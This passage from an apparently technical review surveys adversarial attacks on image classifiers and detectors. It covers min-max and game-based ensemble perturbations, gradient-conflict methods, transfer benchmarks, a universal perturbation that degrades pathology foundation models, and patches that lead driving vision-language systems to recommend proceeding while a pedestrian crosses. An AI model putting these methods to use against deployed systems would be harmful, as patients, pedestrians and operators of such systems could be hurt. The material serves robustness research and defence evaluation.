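which always stays below m/√c. With c = 0.25, an attacker never needs more than 2m, however many classifiers there are.

An ℓ∞ bound limits the change to each pixel separately. Two classifiers that depend on different pixels have perpendicular normals, but the attacker can change both sets of pixels by the full ε without increasing the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm. The required norm rises when fooling both classifiers takes opposite changes to the same pixels. With the normals (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2, which are also perpendicular, fooling one classifier takes an ℓ∞ norm of 0.71m and fooling both takes 1.41m.

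Deep networks have curved decision boundaries, so these formulas apply to them only roughly. But the formulas show that a shared perturbation may exist and still be hard to find, because it has to point in a direction that is not the best one for any single network.

### What averaging optimises

The simplest way to attack several networks is to give them equal weight, as Brown and colleagues did when they optimised a patch over five. The attacker can average the networks' losses, probabilities or logits, and the choice affects which networks the perturbation fools.

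Suppose one network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99 and another gives it 0.01. With cross-entropy, lowering the correct class's logit raises a network's loss at a rate of 1 minus this probability, which is 0.01 for the first network and 0.99 for the second. If both logits respond equally strongly to the pixels and an attacker averages the losses, the second network, which already misclassifies the input, determines nearly the whole step. Averaging the probabilities before taking the logarithm gives both networks the same rate, about 0.01.

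A different weakness of averaging the logits is that an attack can fool the averaged classifier while most of the networks still answer correctly. For example, if there are two classes and the correct one leads by 2 in one network and by 3 in another but trails by 9 in a third, it trails by 1.3 on average. Perdomo and Singer (2019), in *Robust Attacks against Multiple Classifiers*, add that for linear classifiers the gradient of such an average does not depend on which networks the perturbation has already fooled. Those networks therefore keep influencing the search until the averaged classifier is fooled.

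Capping each network's loss limits the problem, as it does when the perturbation has to work on many images. But a cap doesn't give extra weight to a network that is harder to fool than the rest.

### The min-max method

Wang and colleagues make the weights part of the optimisation. They released the method in 2019 and published a revised version in 2021 as *Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization*. Let Fᵢ(δ) be a loss that is high as long as network i labels the perturbed image correctly, so that the attacker now wants low values. The objective is

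$$\min_{\delta\in S}\;\max_{w\in P}\;\sum_{i=1}^{K} w_i\,F_i(\delta)\;-\;\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\Big\|\,w-\frac{\mathbf{1}}{K}\Big\|_2^2$$

where S is again the set of allowed perturbations and P, the simplex, contains every list of K non-negative weights that add up to 1.

Without the last term, the maximum over w puts all the weight on the network with the highest loss, so the attacker minimises the worst loss instead of the average. This is unstable in practice because a step against the worst network can make another network the worst, and the perturbation then swings between them. The regulariser γ penalises weights that differ from 1/K, so the objective moves from the worst case at γ = 0 towards the ordinary average as γ grows.

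Each iteration takes one gradient step on the perturbation and one on the weights:

1. Perturbation: keep w fixed and replace δ with Π_S(δ − α∇Σwᵢ Fᵢ(δ)), which is ordinary projected gradient descent with step size α.
2. Weights: keep δ fixed and compute b = w + β(F − γ(w − 1/K)), where F is the list of current losses and β a second step size.
3. Simplex projection: subtract the same number μ from every entry of b and set negative results to zero, with μ chosen so that the new weights add up to 1.

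The attacker can find μ by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that must contain it. Nearly all the computation goes into the gradients of the losses in the first step, and averaging needs those gradients too.

Suppose three networks start with weights of 1/3 and have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, with β = 0.1 and γ = 1. The penalty has no effect yet because the weights are equal, so b = (0.353, 0.383, 0.533). These add up to 1.27, and subtracting μ = 0.09 from each gives the new weights (0.263, 0.293, 0.443). If the losses didn't change, a second update would give (0.200, 0.257, 0.542), and further updates would end at (0, 0, 1). With γ = 5, the weights would instead settle at about (0.193, 0.253, 0.553), so the two easier networks would keep almost half the weight. In a real attack, δ changes between updates, so the losses change too, and the third network's weight falls again once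 its loss has dropped.

Wang and colleagues use a convergence theorem from earlier work on min-max problems. The theorem requires the gradient of every Fᵢ to be Lipschitz continuous with constant L, meaning that the gradient changes by at most L times the distance moved. S must also be convex, closed and bounded, α must be at most 1/L, and β must be less than 1/γ. Under these conditions, the algorithm converges to a first-order stationary point at a rate of O(1/T), where T is the number of iterations. At such a point, no small change to the perturbation or the weights improves the objective to first order.

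The evidence for the method is experimental, because the theorem guarantees only a stationary point. This can be a poor local solution, and the perturbation found there may not fool every network, or even one. Several of the experiments also fall outside the theorem's conditions. ReLU networks have kinks where the gradient jumps, and an ℓ0 budget isn't convex, since the midpoint between two one-pixel perturbations can change two pixels.

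### Four networks, one image at a time

The main experiment used four networks trained on MNIST: a fully connected network (A), an all-convolutional network (B), the small convolutional network LeNet (C) and an enlarged LeNet (D). Each labelled more than 98% of normal test images correctly. Wang and colleagues ran both attacks for 50 steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. The loss was a variant of Carlini and Wagner's, based on the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit.

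| | Averaging | Min-max |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A on perturbed images | 1.05% | 2.47% |
| Accuracy of B | 0.07% | 0.37% |
| Accuracy of C | 41.10% | 7.39% |
| Accuracy of D | 35.03% | 5.81% |
| Joint success rate | 48.17% | 90.16% |

Averaging fooled A and B almost every time but often failed on C and D. The min-max attack's success rate was about one percentage point lower on A and B and about 31 points higher on C and D. With averaging, C alone limited the joint rate to at most 58.9%.

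The attack computes a new perturbation for each image, so each perturbation is shared across the four networks but not across images. The attacker found a perturbation that fooled all four networks for 90.16% of the images. The experiment doesn't test whether a single perturbation can fool several networks on many images, which would be harder.

Wang and colleagues repeated the comparison with other norms, including ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes. They also moved to CIFAR-10, first with the same four designs and then with the fully connected network alongside VGG-16, ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet. The joint success rates, with averaging first and min-max second, were:

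| Norm | MNIST, A to D | CIFAR-10, A to D | CIFAR-10, larger networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 84.0% → 92.0% | 65.2% → 71.4% | 66.6% → 73.8% |
| ℓ1 | 69.3% → 89.2% | 59.7% → 78.7% | 66.2% → 83.1% |
| ℓ2 | 69.1% → 95.3% | 69.6% → 84.0% | 76.4% → 85.0% |
| ℓ∞ | 48.2% → 90.2% | 73.3% → 84.4% | 70.5% → 81.2% |

Min-max beat averaging in all twelve comparisons. Its largest gain by far was 42 percentage points, in the MNIST ℓ∞ test. On CIFAR-10 the gains ranged from 6 to 19 points. The average improvements that Wang and colleagues quote, such as 40.79% on MNIST, are relative to the averaging result, so they aren't percentage points.

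The CIFAR-10 rates also look somewhat inflated. Wang and colleagues define the success rate as one minus the accuracy on perturbed images, so an image that a network already gets wrong counts as a success. This hardly matters on MNIST, but the fully connected network labels only 55% of normal CIFAR-10 images correctly. Even so, it was the hardest of the four to fool with an ℓ∞ budget, which shows that a poor classifier can still determine the joint rate. Under averaging, it kept an accuracy of 19.7%, while the others fell to between 1.6% and 5.6%.

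Wang and colleagues found the largest gains at moderate budgets of 0.15 to 0.25 on MNIST and 0.03 to 0.05 on CIFAR-10. One would expect this from the linear case, because no perturbation can reach all the boundaries when the budget is very small, and almost any reasonable attack reaches them when it is very large.

During the MNIST attack, the weight on network D rose to 0.45, then fell to 0.3 as the attack began to work on that network. The final weights ranked the networks C, D, A, B, the same order as their accuracies on the perturbed images. An attacker, or someone testing a defence, can therefore use the weights to see which network is hardest to attack.

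In the 2021 version, Wang and colleagues tested whether fixed weights would do as well. They knew which networks were harder to fool and set the weights by hand to 0.2, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.3, which gave a joint rate of 74.3% on MNIST. Attacking only C and D gave 29.3%, worse than plain averaging, because A still had 60% accuracy. The best fixed weights were the mean final weights from the min-max attack, about 0.08, 0.08, 0.54 and 0.30, which gave 77.8%.

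So about 70% of the gain over averaging comes from giving the networks suitable unequal weights, and the rest from adjusting those weights for each image and during the attack. The split was similar on CIFAR-10, where the joint rates were 73.3% for averaging, 81.0% for the fixed final weights and 84.4% for min-max. Hand-set weights reached 73.5%, barely better than averaging. The only hand-set weights listed in the paper give LeNet the most weight, but the hardest CIFAR-10 network was the fully connected one.

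### Groups of images

The same algorithm can share a perturbation across images if each Fᵢ stands for an image instead of a network. Wang and colleagues divided 10,000 test images at random into groups of K and computed one perturbation per group against a single network, with 20 steps and an ℓ∞ budget. The joint rates for whole groups, again with averaging first, fell steeply as the groups grew:

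| Network | K = 2 | K = 4 | K = 5 | K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 94.5% → 97.0% | 56.6% → 72.3% | 38.1% → 53.7% | 3.5% → 6.7% |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 82.6% → 85.9% | 63.9% → 70.4% | 55.2% → 63.3% | 22.4% → 30.8% |
| GoogLeNet, CIFAR-10 | 72.5% → 77.8% | 32.7% → 46.2% | 19.6% → 33.7% | 0.4% → 2.4% |

The budgets differ between networks, so the rows show how the rates depend on K and not which network is the weakest.

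The joint success rate falls partly because a larger group has more images on which the perturbation can fail. On VGG-16, perturbations from averaging fooled the network on 85.9% of the individual images at K = 10. If successes on different images were independent, a perturbation would succeed on all ten images in a group 0.859¹⁰ of the time, or about 22%, and the measured joint rate was 22.4%. On GoogLeNet, sharing a perturbation among more images also lowered the success rate on individual images, from 85.0% at K = 2 to 59.0% at K = 10.

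The min-max attack does not follow this pattern. At K = 10 on VGG-16, it fooled the network on fewer individual images, 79.1%. Under independence, that would give a joint rate of about 10%, but the measured rate was 30.8%. Its failures must therefore be concentrated in certain groups, leaving more groups with none. An attacker who wants to fool a network on as many images as possible would often do better with averaging at this group size, although min-max improved both rates on one CIFAR-10 network.

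The image weights follow a pattern similar to that of the network weights. On MNIST, clearly drawn, bold digits tended to receive the largest weights, and these images usually also needed the largest perturbations when Wang and colleagues attacked them individually.

These perturbations are tailored to the images in their group, and Wang and colleagues report success only on those images. Universal perturbations also have to work on new images, so a good average over a large sample is a more natural goal. Worst-case weights would focus the optimisation on the most resistant images in the sample, including some that no small perturbation can affect. The results for groups are therefore weak evidence that min-max would improve universal perturbations.

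### The attack as a zero-sum game

Min-max optimisation still returns a single perturbation, and sometimes no single perturbation within the budget fools every network. Perdomo and Singer let the attacker choose at random among several. They describe the situation as a zero-sum game in which a defender picks a network, an attacker picks a perturbation within the budget, and the attacker scores 1 if the network answers wrongly and 0 otherwise. Both players may randomise. The attacker looks for a distribution q over perturbations that solves

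$$\max_{q}\;\min_{i}\;\Pr_{\delta\sim q}\big[\text{network } i \text{ mislabels } x+\delta\big]$$

In the linear example with normals at 180°, a single perturbation fools at most one of the two classifiers, so a defender who knows the perturbation can always pick one it doesn't fool. An attacker who chooses between the two directions with equal probability fools each classifier half the time. With three classifiers, if each pair has a perturbation that fools both but no perturbation fools all three, choosing uniformly at random among the three pairwise perturbations fools each classifier with probability 2/3. The guaranteed probability reaches 1 only when a single perturbation fools all the networks, so the game extends the joint success criterion to cases where no such perturbation exists.

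Perdomo and Singer compute the attacker's strategy with multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm for such games. All networks start with equal weight. In each round, the attacker finds the perturbation that fools the networks with the largest total weight. The algorithm multiplies the weight of every fooled network by 1 − η, then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. With five networks and η = 0.23, a perturbation that fools four of them lowers each of their weights from 0.20 to about 0.19 and raises the fifth network's weight to about 0.25. After T rounds, the attacker draws at random from all T perturbations. The number of rounds needed to get within a distance d of the best possible guarantee is on the order of ln(K)/d², so it grows very slowly with the number of networks, K.

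Like Wang and colleagues' method, Perdomo and Singer's shifts weight towards the networks that still classify correctly. It collects a new perturbation in every round, whereas Wang and colleagues refine a single one.

The guarantee requires an exact solution in every round. K linear classifiers divide the space of images into convex regions, one for each combination of labels, and an attacker can search these one by one with convex optimisation. With k classes there are up to kᴷ regions, which is manageable for a few classifiers but not for many. The general problem is NP-hard, as Perdomo and Singer conclude, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. This follows because the problem includes, as a special case, finding the half-space that contains the most points from a given set, which is known to be NP-hard. Perdomo and Singer's own proof strictly concerns hitting one exact total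 weight, and fooling every classifier is easy in the instances it constructs.

For neural networks, projected gradient descent on a weighted sum of losses replaces the exact search. Each loss drops to zero once its network's output is wrong, so that network no longer affects the gradient unless its output becomes correct again.

Perdomo and Singer tested the gradient version on five ImageNet networks (ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-13, VGG-19 and DenseNet-161), using 100 images that all five labelled correctly. The ℓ2 budget was 0.8 with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, about a tenth of what Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used for universal perturbations. For each image, Perdomo and Singer recorded the attack's success rate against the network it fooled least often, then averaged these rates over the images. For a single perturbation, this average equals the joint success rate.

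| Attack | Five linear classifiers, MNIST | Five networks, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best perturbation for one network | 0% | 1% |
| Averaged classifier | 45% | 45% |
| Exact search, one perturbation | 70% | – |
| Exact search, randomised | 83.2% | – |
| Loss that ignores fooled networks, equal weights | – | 64% |
| Same loss, randomised over 30 rounds | 48% | 75.8% |

On ImageNet, a perturbation computed for one network almost never fooled all five. Replacing the averaged classifier with the new loss raised the rate of fooling all five by 19 percentage points, and the game's reweighting added 12 more. The first gain isn't entirely due to the loss, because the attack on the averaged classifier also used a different optimiser and, in its standard setting, far fewer steps. However, Perdomo and Singer tried neighbouring settings for that attack and reported the best results.

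The linear results are especially useful because the search is exact. On 30% of the images, no single perturbation within the budget fooled all five classifiers, so better optimisation could not have raised the joint rate above 70%. Averaging reached 45%, so it missed a shared perturbation on about a quarter of the images. The gradient version of the game did little better here, at 48%, far below the exact method's 83.2%. Its success on ImageNet therefore doesn't show that it comes close to the best possible attack there.

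### Conflicting gradients

Even after reweighting, a step that improves the weighted sum of the losses can make the perturbation less effective against one network. Suppose the attacker now wants to raise two networks' losses, whose gradients are g₁ = (4, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1). The average gradient is (1.5, 0.5). Its inner product with g₂ is −1, so a small step along it lowers the second loss while raising the first.

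Multi-objective optimisation seeks a direction that raises every loss. The standard method uses the shortest weighted average of the gradients. In the example, the weights are about 0.23 and 0.77, which give the direction (0.15, 0.77). Its inner product with each gradient is 0.62, so both losses rise at the same rate. If the gradients point in exactly opposite directions, the shortest average is zero and the method stops, because no small step can raise both losses.

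Bui, Le and colleagues (2023) found in *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* that applying this method directly to attacks works poorly because a single network tends to dominate. One possible mathematical reason is that when one gradient is very short, the shortest sum consists almost entirely of that gradient, so a network whose loss has gone flat can determine the whole step. The method also keeps trying to raise the loss of networks that the perturbation has already fooled.

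Their remedy adds a penalty to the choice of weights. If s of K networks already answer wrongly and W is the total weight on them, the penalty is the sum of their squared weights plus W²/(K − s). It is zero only when all the weight lies on the networks that still answer correctly. The original term still favours directions that help against every network, which makes the networks that already answer wrongly less likely to return to the correct answer.

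Bui and colleagues criticise the pure worst-case objective because optimising against only the hardest network makes the perturbation less effective on the others, which is also why Wang and colleagues added their regulariser. Bui and colleagues report clearly higher success rates than earlier methods on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They compared the methods on networks that had undergone adversarial training, which uses perturbed images to make a network more robust. On normally trained networks, the attacks were already so successful that the methods' results barely differed.

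In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) address the same conflict for camouflage on physical objects. They optimise the surface texture of a three-dimensional object so that several object detectors fail to find it. A detector locates objects in a picture as well as naming them. A renderer draws the textured object into scenes from a driving simulator, and the attack computes each detector's gradient with respect to the texture. The attack has two goals for each detector, to suppress its final output and to flatten the features in its middle layers.

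Liu and colleagues argue that conflicts between the networks' gradients are worse when optimising a texture than in ordinary digital attacks, because a texture has fewer adjustable values than a freely perturbed image. They reject weighting the gradients equally, because opposing gradients then cancel, and they also reject earlier methods that discard the conflicting parts. Their method, orthogonal gradient alignment, measures the angle between gradients, projects the conflicting components so that they no longer oppose each other, and then realigns the results into one common direction.

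Such a projection usually removes from each gradient the part that points against the other. In the example above, (4, 0) becomes (2, 2) and (−1, 1) becomes (0, 1). Their sum, (2, 3), has a positive inner product with both original gradients, so a small step along it now raises both losses. A plain projection also removes part of each detector's contribution, which the realignment is meant to preserve.

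Liu and colleagues also use the gradients to decide which detectors to attack together. They compute the cosine between the gradients of every pair of candidates and pick a varied set with a greedy algorithm. If the cosines are close to 1, the detectors are so alike that adding another contributes little. If they are strongly negative, the gradients conflict too much for a joint attack to work well. In the linear case, the same cosine determines the size of the shared perturbation, which is 1.41m at a cosine of 0 and 2m at −0.5. Liu and colleagues accept some conflict because they want the camouflage to work on unseen detectors too. An attacker who only cares about the known detectors would prefer similar ones.

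### Do the gains hold on large networks?

These experiments don't show how much min-max weighting would help on large current networks. Wang and colleagues tested it on images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, with network designs from 2016 or earlier. Perdomo and Singer's ImageNet networks are closer to practical use, but they are also older designs, and a test with 100 images is too small to measure a difference of a few points reliably. Liu and colleagues' framework is recent, but it optimises a rendered texture instead of a perturbation with a norm budget, and it targets detectors instead of classifiers.

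Size alone probably matters less than how the networks differ. Adaptive weights can help only if averaging leaves some network unfooled and the budget still allows a perturbation that fools them all. Bui and colleagues' experience suggests that normally trained networks often don't meet the first condition, because simple attacks already succeed on nearly every image. Adaptive weights are more promising for a mixed set. If most of the networks are easy to fool and one has had adversarial training, averaging can direct much of the optimisation at the easy ones, as it did on MNIST.

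Min-max takes little more computation than averaging, because both need the same gradients and the weight update adds almost nothing. The randomised attack takes more, since Perdomo and Singer ran 30 separate optimisations for each image. Anyone who measures the robustness of a set of networks by averaging alone risks overestimating it. On MNIST, averaging found a working joint perturbation for about half the images, while min-max found one for 90%.

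## Does the perturbation fool networks it was not computed on?

An attacker who relies on transfer computes the perturbation on surrogates, which are the attacker's own networks used in place of the unknown target. "Transfer" can mean that a perturbation computed for one photograph also fools other networks on that photograph, or that a universal perturbation fools other networks on photographs not used to compute it, which is harder. Most large comparisons of attacks measure the first kind of transfer, so their success rates don't directly apply to universal perturbations.

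### The 2016 cross-network table

The claim that universal perturbations also carry over between networks goes back to a table by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. They took their six perturbations with an ℓ∞ budget of 10, one per network, and tested each on all six networks. The fooling rates, with each perturbation's own network on the diagonal, were:

| Computed for | CaffeNet | VGG-F | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | GoogLeNet | ResNet-152 |
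|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 93.3% | 74.0% | 39.9% | 39.9% | 47.7% | 48.0% |
| VGG-F | 71.8% | 93.7% | 42.1% | 42.1% | 48.4% | 47.4% |
| VGG-16 | 55.8% | 63.4% | 78.3% | 73.1% | 56.5% | 63.4% |
| VGG-19 | 57.2% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 77.8% | 53.6% | 58.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 43.8% | 46.2% | 39.2% | 39.8% | 78.9% | 45.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 46.3% | 46.3% | 47.0% | 45.5% | 50.5% | 84.0% |

Off the diagonal, the rates range from 39.2% (GoogLeNet to VGG-16) to 74.0% (CaffeNet to VGG-F).

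The four best transfers are all between networks with similar designs. VGG-16 and VGG-19 are versions of one design with 16 and 19 layers, and CaffeNet and VGG-F are both eight-layer networks modelled on AlexNet, an influential network from 2012. The fooling rate averages 73% within these two pairs and 49% over the other 26 combinations. VGG-F and VGG-16 are less alike in design than their names suggest, and VGG-F's perturbation fools CaffeNet far more often than it fools VGG-16.

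Similarity between two networks is the same in both directions, so it can't fully explain why VGG-16's perturbation fools VGG-F on 63.4% of the images while VGG-F's fools VGG-16 on 42.1%. One reason may be that VGG-F is easier to fool in general, since its own perturbation fools it on 93.7% of the images. VGG-19's perturbation fools each of the tested networks on more than 53% of the images, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues concluded that such perturbations are, to some extent, "doubly universal".

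All six are convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, so the table can't show how well the perturbations transfer to other types of network. It also leaves out random noise. Random perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of 2,000 fooled CaffeNet on 10% of the images, but a perturbation that changes every value by 10 has an ℓ2 norm of about 3,900. Random noise of that size would therefore probably fool the networks on more than 10% of the images, and part of the table's lower fooling rates, those of 40% to 50%, may depend little on the perturbation's pattern.

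### Why several surrogates work better than one

Suppose an image is at the same distance m from the boundaries of two linear classifiers, whose normals are at an angle θ to each other. An attacker who knows only the first classifier moves the image straight towards its boundary. Only a fraction cos θ of this movement is towards the boundary of the second, held-out classifier, so crossing that boundary takes a perturbation of norm m/cos θ. An attacker who knew both classifiers could cross both boundaries with a norm of only m/cos(θ/2). At 60°, the two norms are 2m and 1.15m.

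Now let the attacker average the directions of K surrogates. If every pair of normals has the same positive cosine c, including the pairs with the held-out classifier, the norm needed to cross the held-out boundary is

$$\frac{m}{c}\,\sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)\,c}{K}}$$

With c = 0.25, this gives 4m for one surrogate, 2.65m for four and 2.18m for sixteen, and it never falls below 2m however many are used. Averaging weakens what is specific to one surrogate and keeps what they have in common. Most of the reduction therefore comes from the first few surrogates, and adding a copy of a network already in the ensemble doesn't help.

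*Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred transfer attacks and tests them under the same settings. The tests used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255 and ten steps, with a new perturbation for each photograph. The basic attack was projected gradient descent with momentum, in which each step also follows a decaying sum of earlier gradients. When the perturbations were computed on ResNet-50 alone, the attack succeeded 22.8% of the time on average against four vision transformers, which divide an image into squares and learn which squares to relate to each other. The average rose to 54.4% when the perturbations were computed on VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as well, although all four of these networks were convolutional.

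An attack can also fit a single surrogate too closely. Ten plain gradient steps fooled the surrogate, ResNet-50, on 99.6% of the images and VGG-16 on 36.5%. One large step fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% and VGG-16 on 54.6%. An attacker who chose between these two attacks by their success on the surrogate would therefore pick the one that transfers less well to VGG-16. An attack with momentum did better than both on each network, fooling ResNet-50 on 99.9% of the images and VGG-16 on 57.9%.

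### Flat optima that lie close together

Even with a fixed ensemble, an attack can end at many different perturbations with similar losses. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, propose a way to choose among them. Let Fᵢ again be a loss that the attacker wants to lower for network i, and let pᵢ be the local optimum of Fᵢ nearest to the perturbed image x. Near pᵢ, the loss is approximately a quadratic function, so the expected loss over all possible target networks is roughly

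$$\mathbb{E}_i\Big[F_i(p_i) + \tfrac12\,(x-p_i)^\top H_i\,(x-p_i)\Big]$$

where Hᵢ, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives and describes how sharply the loss curves at pᵢ. The first term offers little room for improvement, because local optima of neural networks tend to have nearly the same value. Chen and colleagues therefore work on the second. They bound the expectation of the quadratic form by the product of two averages, the average size of Hᵢ and the average squared distance between x and pᵢ.

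In one dimension, suppose that two networks have their optima at 0 and 2 and the attacker settles at 1. Each loss is then 0.5 above its minimum if the second derivative is 1, and 5 above if it is 10. A flatter loss therefore helps the attacker, and so would moving the optima closer together. Chen and colleagues call a point a common weakness of the networks if the loss around it is flat and each network has an optimum nearby. Their bound assumes, without proof, that sharpness and distance are uncorrelated across networks, so it motivates the method more than it justifies it.

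Each iteration of the attack has four steps:

1. Step back: move the image a short distance in the direction that makes the attack on the averaged logits worse.
2. Visit: from there, take a small step against each surrogate in turn, with a fresh gradient rescaled to length 1 and a momentum that carries over from one surrogate to the next.
3. Move: return to the starting image, add the whole displacement to a second momentum, and change every pixel value by a fixed amount in the direction of that momentum's sign.
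4. Clip: bring the perturbation back within the budget.

The first step comes from sharpness-aware minimisation, a technique for training networks. The attacker computes the next gradients at a nearby point where the attack works less well, which favours regions where small shifts weaken the attack only slightly.

The second step brings the optima together because the order of events matters. Take two surrogates with gradients g₁ and g₂, and leave out the rescaling and the momentum. When the attacker computes the second gradient, the image has already moved by −βg₁, where β is the step size. Averaged over both orders, the total displacement is approximately

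$$-\beta\,(g_1+g_2) \;+\; \frac{\beta^2}{2}\,\nabla(g_1\cdot g_2)$$

The first part is the ordinary averaged attack, and the second raises the inner product of the two gradients. At an optimum of the average loss, g₁ and g₂ cancel, so their inner product is negative unless both are zero. Raising it towards zero leads to a point close to an optimum for each network separately. If the gradients have length 1, the inner product is the cosine of the angle between them, which in the linear case determines how much more a perturbation must change the input to fool both networks.

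Chen and colleagues tested the method with six surrogates: four normally trained ResNets, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained transformer, XCiT-S12. They attacked 31 other models, computing a separate perturbation of at most 16/255 for each image. Against the strongest defended models, the success rate was 30% higher than with momentum and averaged logits. Searching for flat regions helped against every kind of target. Visiting the surrogates in succession helped most when the target resembled one of them, as with the transformer ViT-B/16, where it raised the success rate by nearly 30%. Each iteration takes twice as much computation as with momentum alone, but the method still performed better with half as many iterations.

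Combined with another attack, the method reached a success rate of 100% against four randomised defences and 97.5% against DiffPure, which first cleans the image with a diffusion model. The network behind these defences was a ResNet-50, which is also the architecture of two of the surrogates. The results are therefore better evidence about the defences than about transfer between unlike networks.

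A separate experiment, with a patch against object detectors, bears on universal perturbations. Chen and colleagues computed the patch on two detectors, YOLOv3 and YOLOv5, and tested it on new photographs and six more detectors. They measured mean average precision, a detection accuracy score out of 100, where a lower score means a stronger attack. On the six held-out detectors, the score averaged 54.9 with a patch computed on YOLOv3 alone, 41.1 with one computed on YOLOv5 alone, 37.4 when the attacker averaged the two losses, and 12.4 with the common-weakness method. With that last method, the score was between 6.6 and 11.1 on the four held-out detectors from the YOLO family, 14.4 on Faster R-CNN and 25.6 on SSD, which have different designs.

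Part of this gain is unrelated to transfer, since the method evidently also finds patches that work better on new images. The common-weakness patch lowered the score of YOLOv3 itself to 2.3, while a patch optimised for YOLOv3 alone lowered it only to 12.35.

### Which comparisons between methods are fair

In the 2026 benchmark, the common-weakness method did worse than plain averaging. Its surrogates were ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. The first column below gives the published average over all 13 test networks, and the other two give averages over subsets of them:

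| Ensemble attack | All 13 networks | Four transformers | Five defended networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 66.8% | 54.4% | 50.4% |
| Adaptive weights (AdaEA) | 67.1% | 54.1% | 51.5% |
| Reduced gradient variance (SVRE) | 66.2% | 54.2% | 49.2% |
| Learned weights (SMER) | 65.3% | 55.3% | 48.7% |
| Common weakness (CWA) | 59.7% | 39.7% | 46.0% |
| Sampled variants of a network (MBA) | 74.1% | 71.0% | 56.6% |

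The reversal is most likely due to the choice of surrogates. Chen and colleagues' ensemble included a transformer and two adversarially trained networks, while the benchmark's ensemble included neither type. If successive visits mainly help against targets that resemble a surrogate, they would help little in the benchmark.

In Wang, Ge and colleagues' results, only MBA, which fine-tunes a network and samples many variants of it, is clearly better than plain averaging. AdaEA beats averaging by 0.3 percentage points, and SVRE, SMER and the common-weakness method all do worse than averaging. These results don't support their conclusion that methods with adaptive weights or adjusted gradients outperform it.

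Their advice on fair comparison is sounder. They recommend comparing attacks within one category, such as ensemble methods or methods that transform the input, because attacks from different categories can be combined. Several papers on input transformations had compared their methods only with gradient methods, which are usually weaker. Others had left out strong older baselines such as variance tuning, a gradient method from 2021 that averages 52.7% in the benchmark, compared with 39.9% for the later AdaMSI-FGM. Results also depend on which weights a network uses, since the torchvision library's newer ResNet weights are more robust than its old ones. Attackers should save the perturbed images as ordinary image files before testing, since rounding can weaken a perturbation. Authors should also report how much computation their attacks need, because many recent attacks compute several gradients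 per step.

The benchmark's averages are raised by including the surrogates, on which nearly every attack succeeds. The success rate also counts every wrong answer, including those the network would have given without a perturbation. On an adversarially trained network, ten plain gradient steps on ResNet-50 scored 39.7% and the four-network ensemble scored 43.4%. Most of that is probably the network's ordinary error, so the attacks probably added only a few percentage points.

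Variety can also come from altering the image instead of enlarging the ensemble. OPS, an attack that combines gradients from many transformed and randomly perturbed copies of the image, fooled the four transformers on 90.6% to 97.1% of the images with ResNet-50 as its only surrogate. These rates are higher than those of every ensemble attack in the table, though the comparison is between different categories of attack and OPS computes many more gradients.

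### A universal perturbation for seven pathology models

Those percentages all come from perturbations computed separately for each image. In *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Pathology Foundation Models*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested one fixed perturbation on both new images and new networks. They attacked seven foundation models, which are large networks trained on millions of microscope images. Hospitals or researchers can use these networks to extract image features for many tasks.

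The team computed the perturbation on one model, UNI2-h, from 900 images of colorectal tissue, with an ℓ∞ budget of 20/255. The attack needs no labels. It lowers the cosine similarity between the features of the original image and those of the perturbed one, and it randomly masks parts of the computation so that the perturbation doesn't depend on details specific to UNI2-h. Computing the perturbation took about 13 minutes on one graphics card. To test it, the team trained a simple linear classifier on each model's features of unperturbed images and applied the perturbation to images from 50 other patients.

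Accuracy on UNI2-h fell to 12.27%, close to the 11% expected from guessing among nine tissue types. On models the attacker had never used, accuracy fell from 97.23% to 25.52% (Virchow2) and from 96.42% to 48.69% (Prov-GigaPath). Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, so the pattern matters, not only the strength. The perturbation also lowered accuracy by about 20% on images of other tumour types from a different collection.

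As in the photograph benchmark, fitting the surrogate, UNI2-h, too closely made the perturbation less effective on other models. Without the random masking, the perturbation worked better on UNI2-h and worse on the other models. Larger optimisation steps kept improving the attack on UNI2-h, but the attack on the other models was strongest at a medium step size.

Wang, Yang and colleagues also computed perturbations on pools of several models, switching to a random model from the pool every eight steps. With larger pools, the damage to models outside the pool became broader and more even, while the damage to each model inside it shrank. Models in the pool still suffered more than those outside. An attacker can therefore choose between severely harming one known model and moderately harming many unknown ones. We would expect this trade-off from the linear formulas, because the average direction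 moves away from each pooled model's own best direction as the pool grows.

### Patches and planners for driving

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* reports high transfer between three systems that describe a road scene in words and recommend an action. In a simulator, a patch on a bus shelter had to make the system recommend driving on while a pedestrian crossed. The patches came from about 6,000 queries each, without gradients. With five trials per combination, the attack success rates at the crossing were:

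| Patch computed for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |
| All three | 64.3% | 69.8% | 63.5% |

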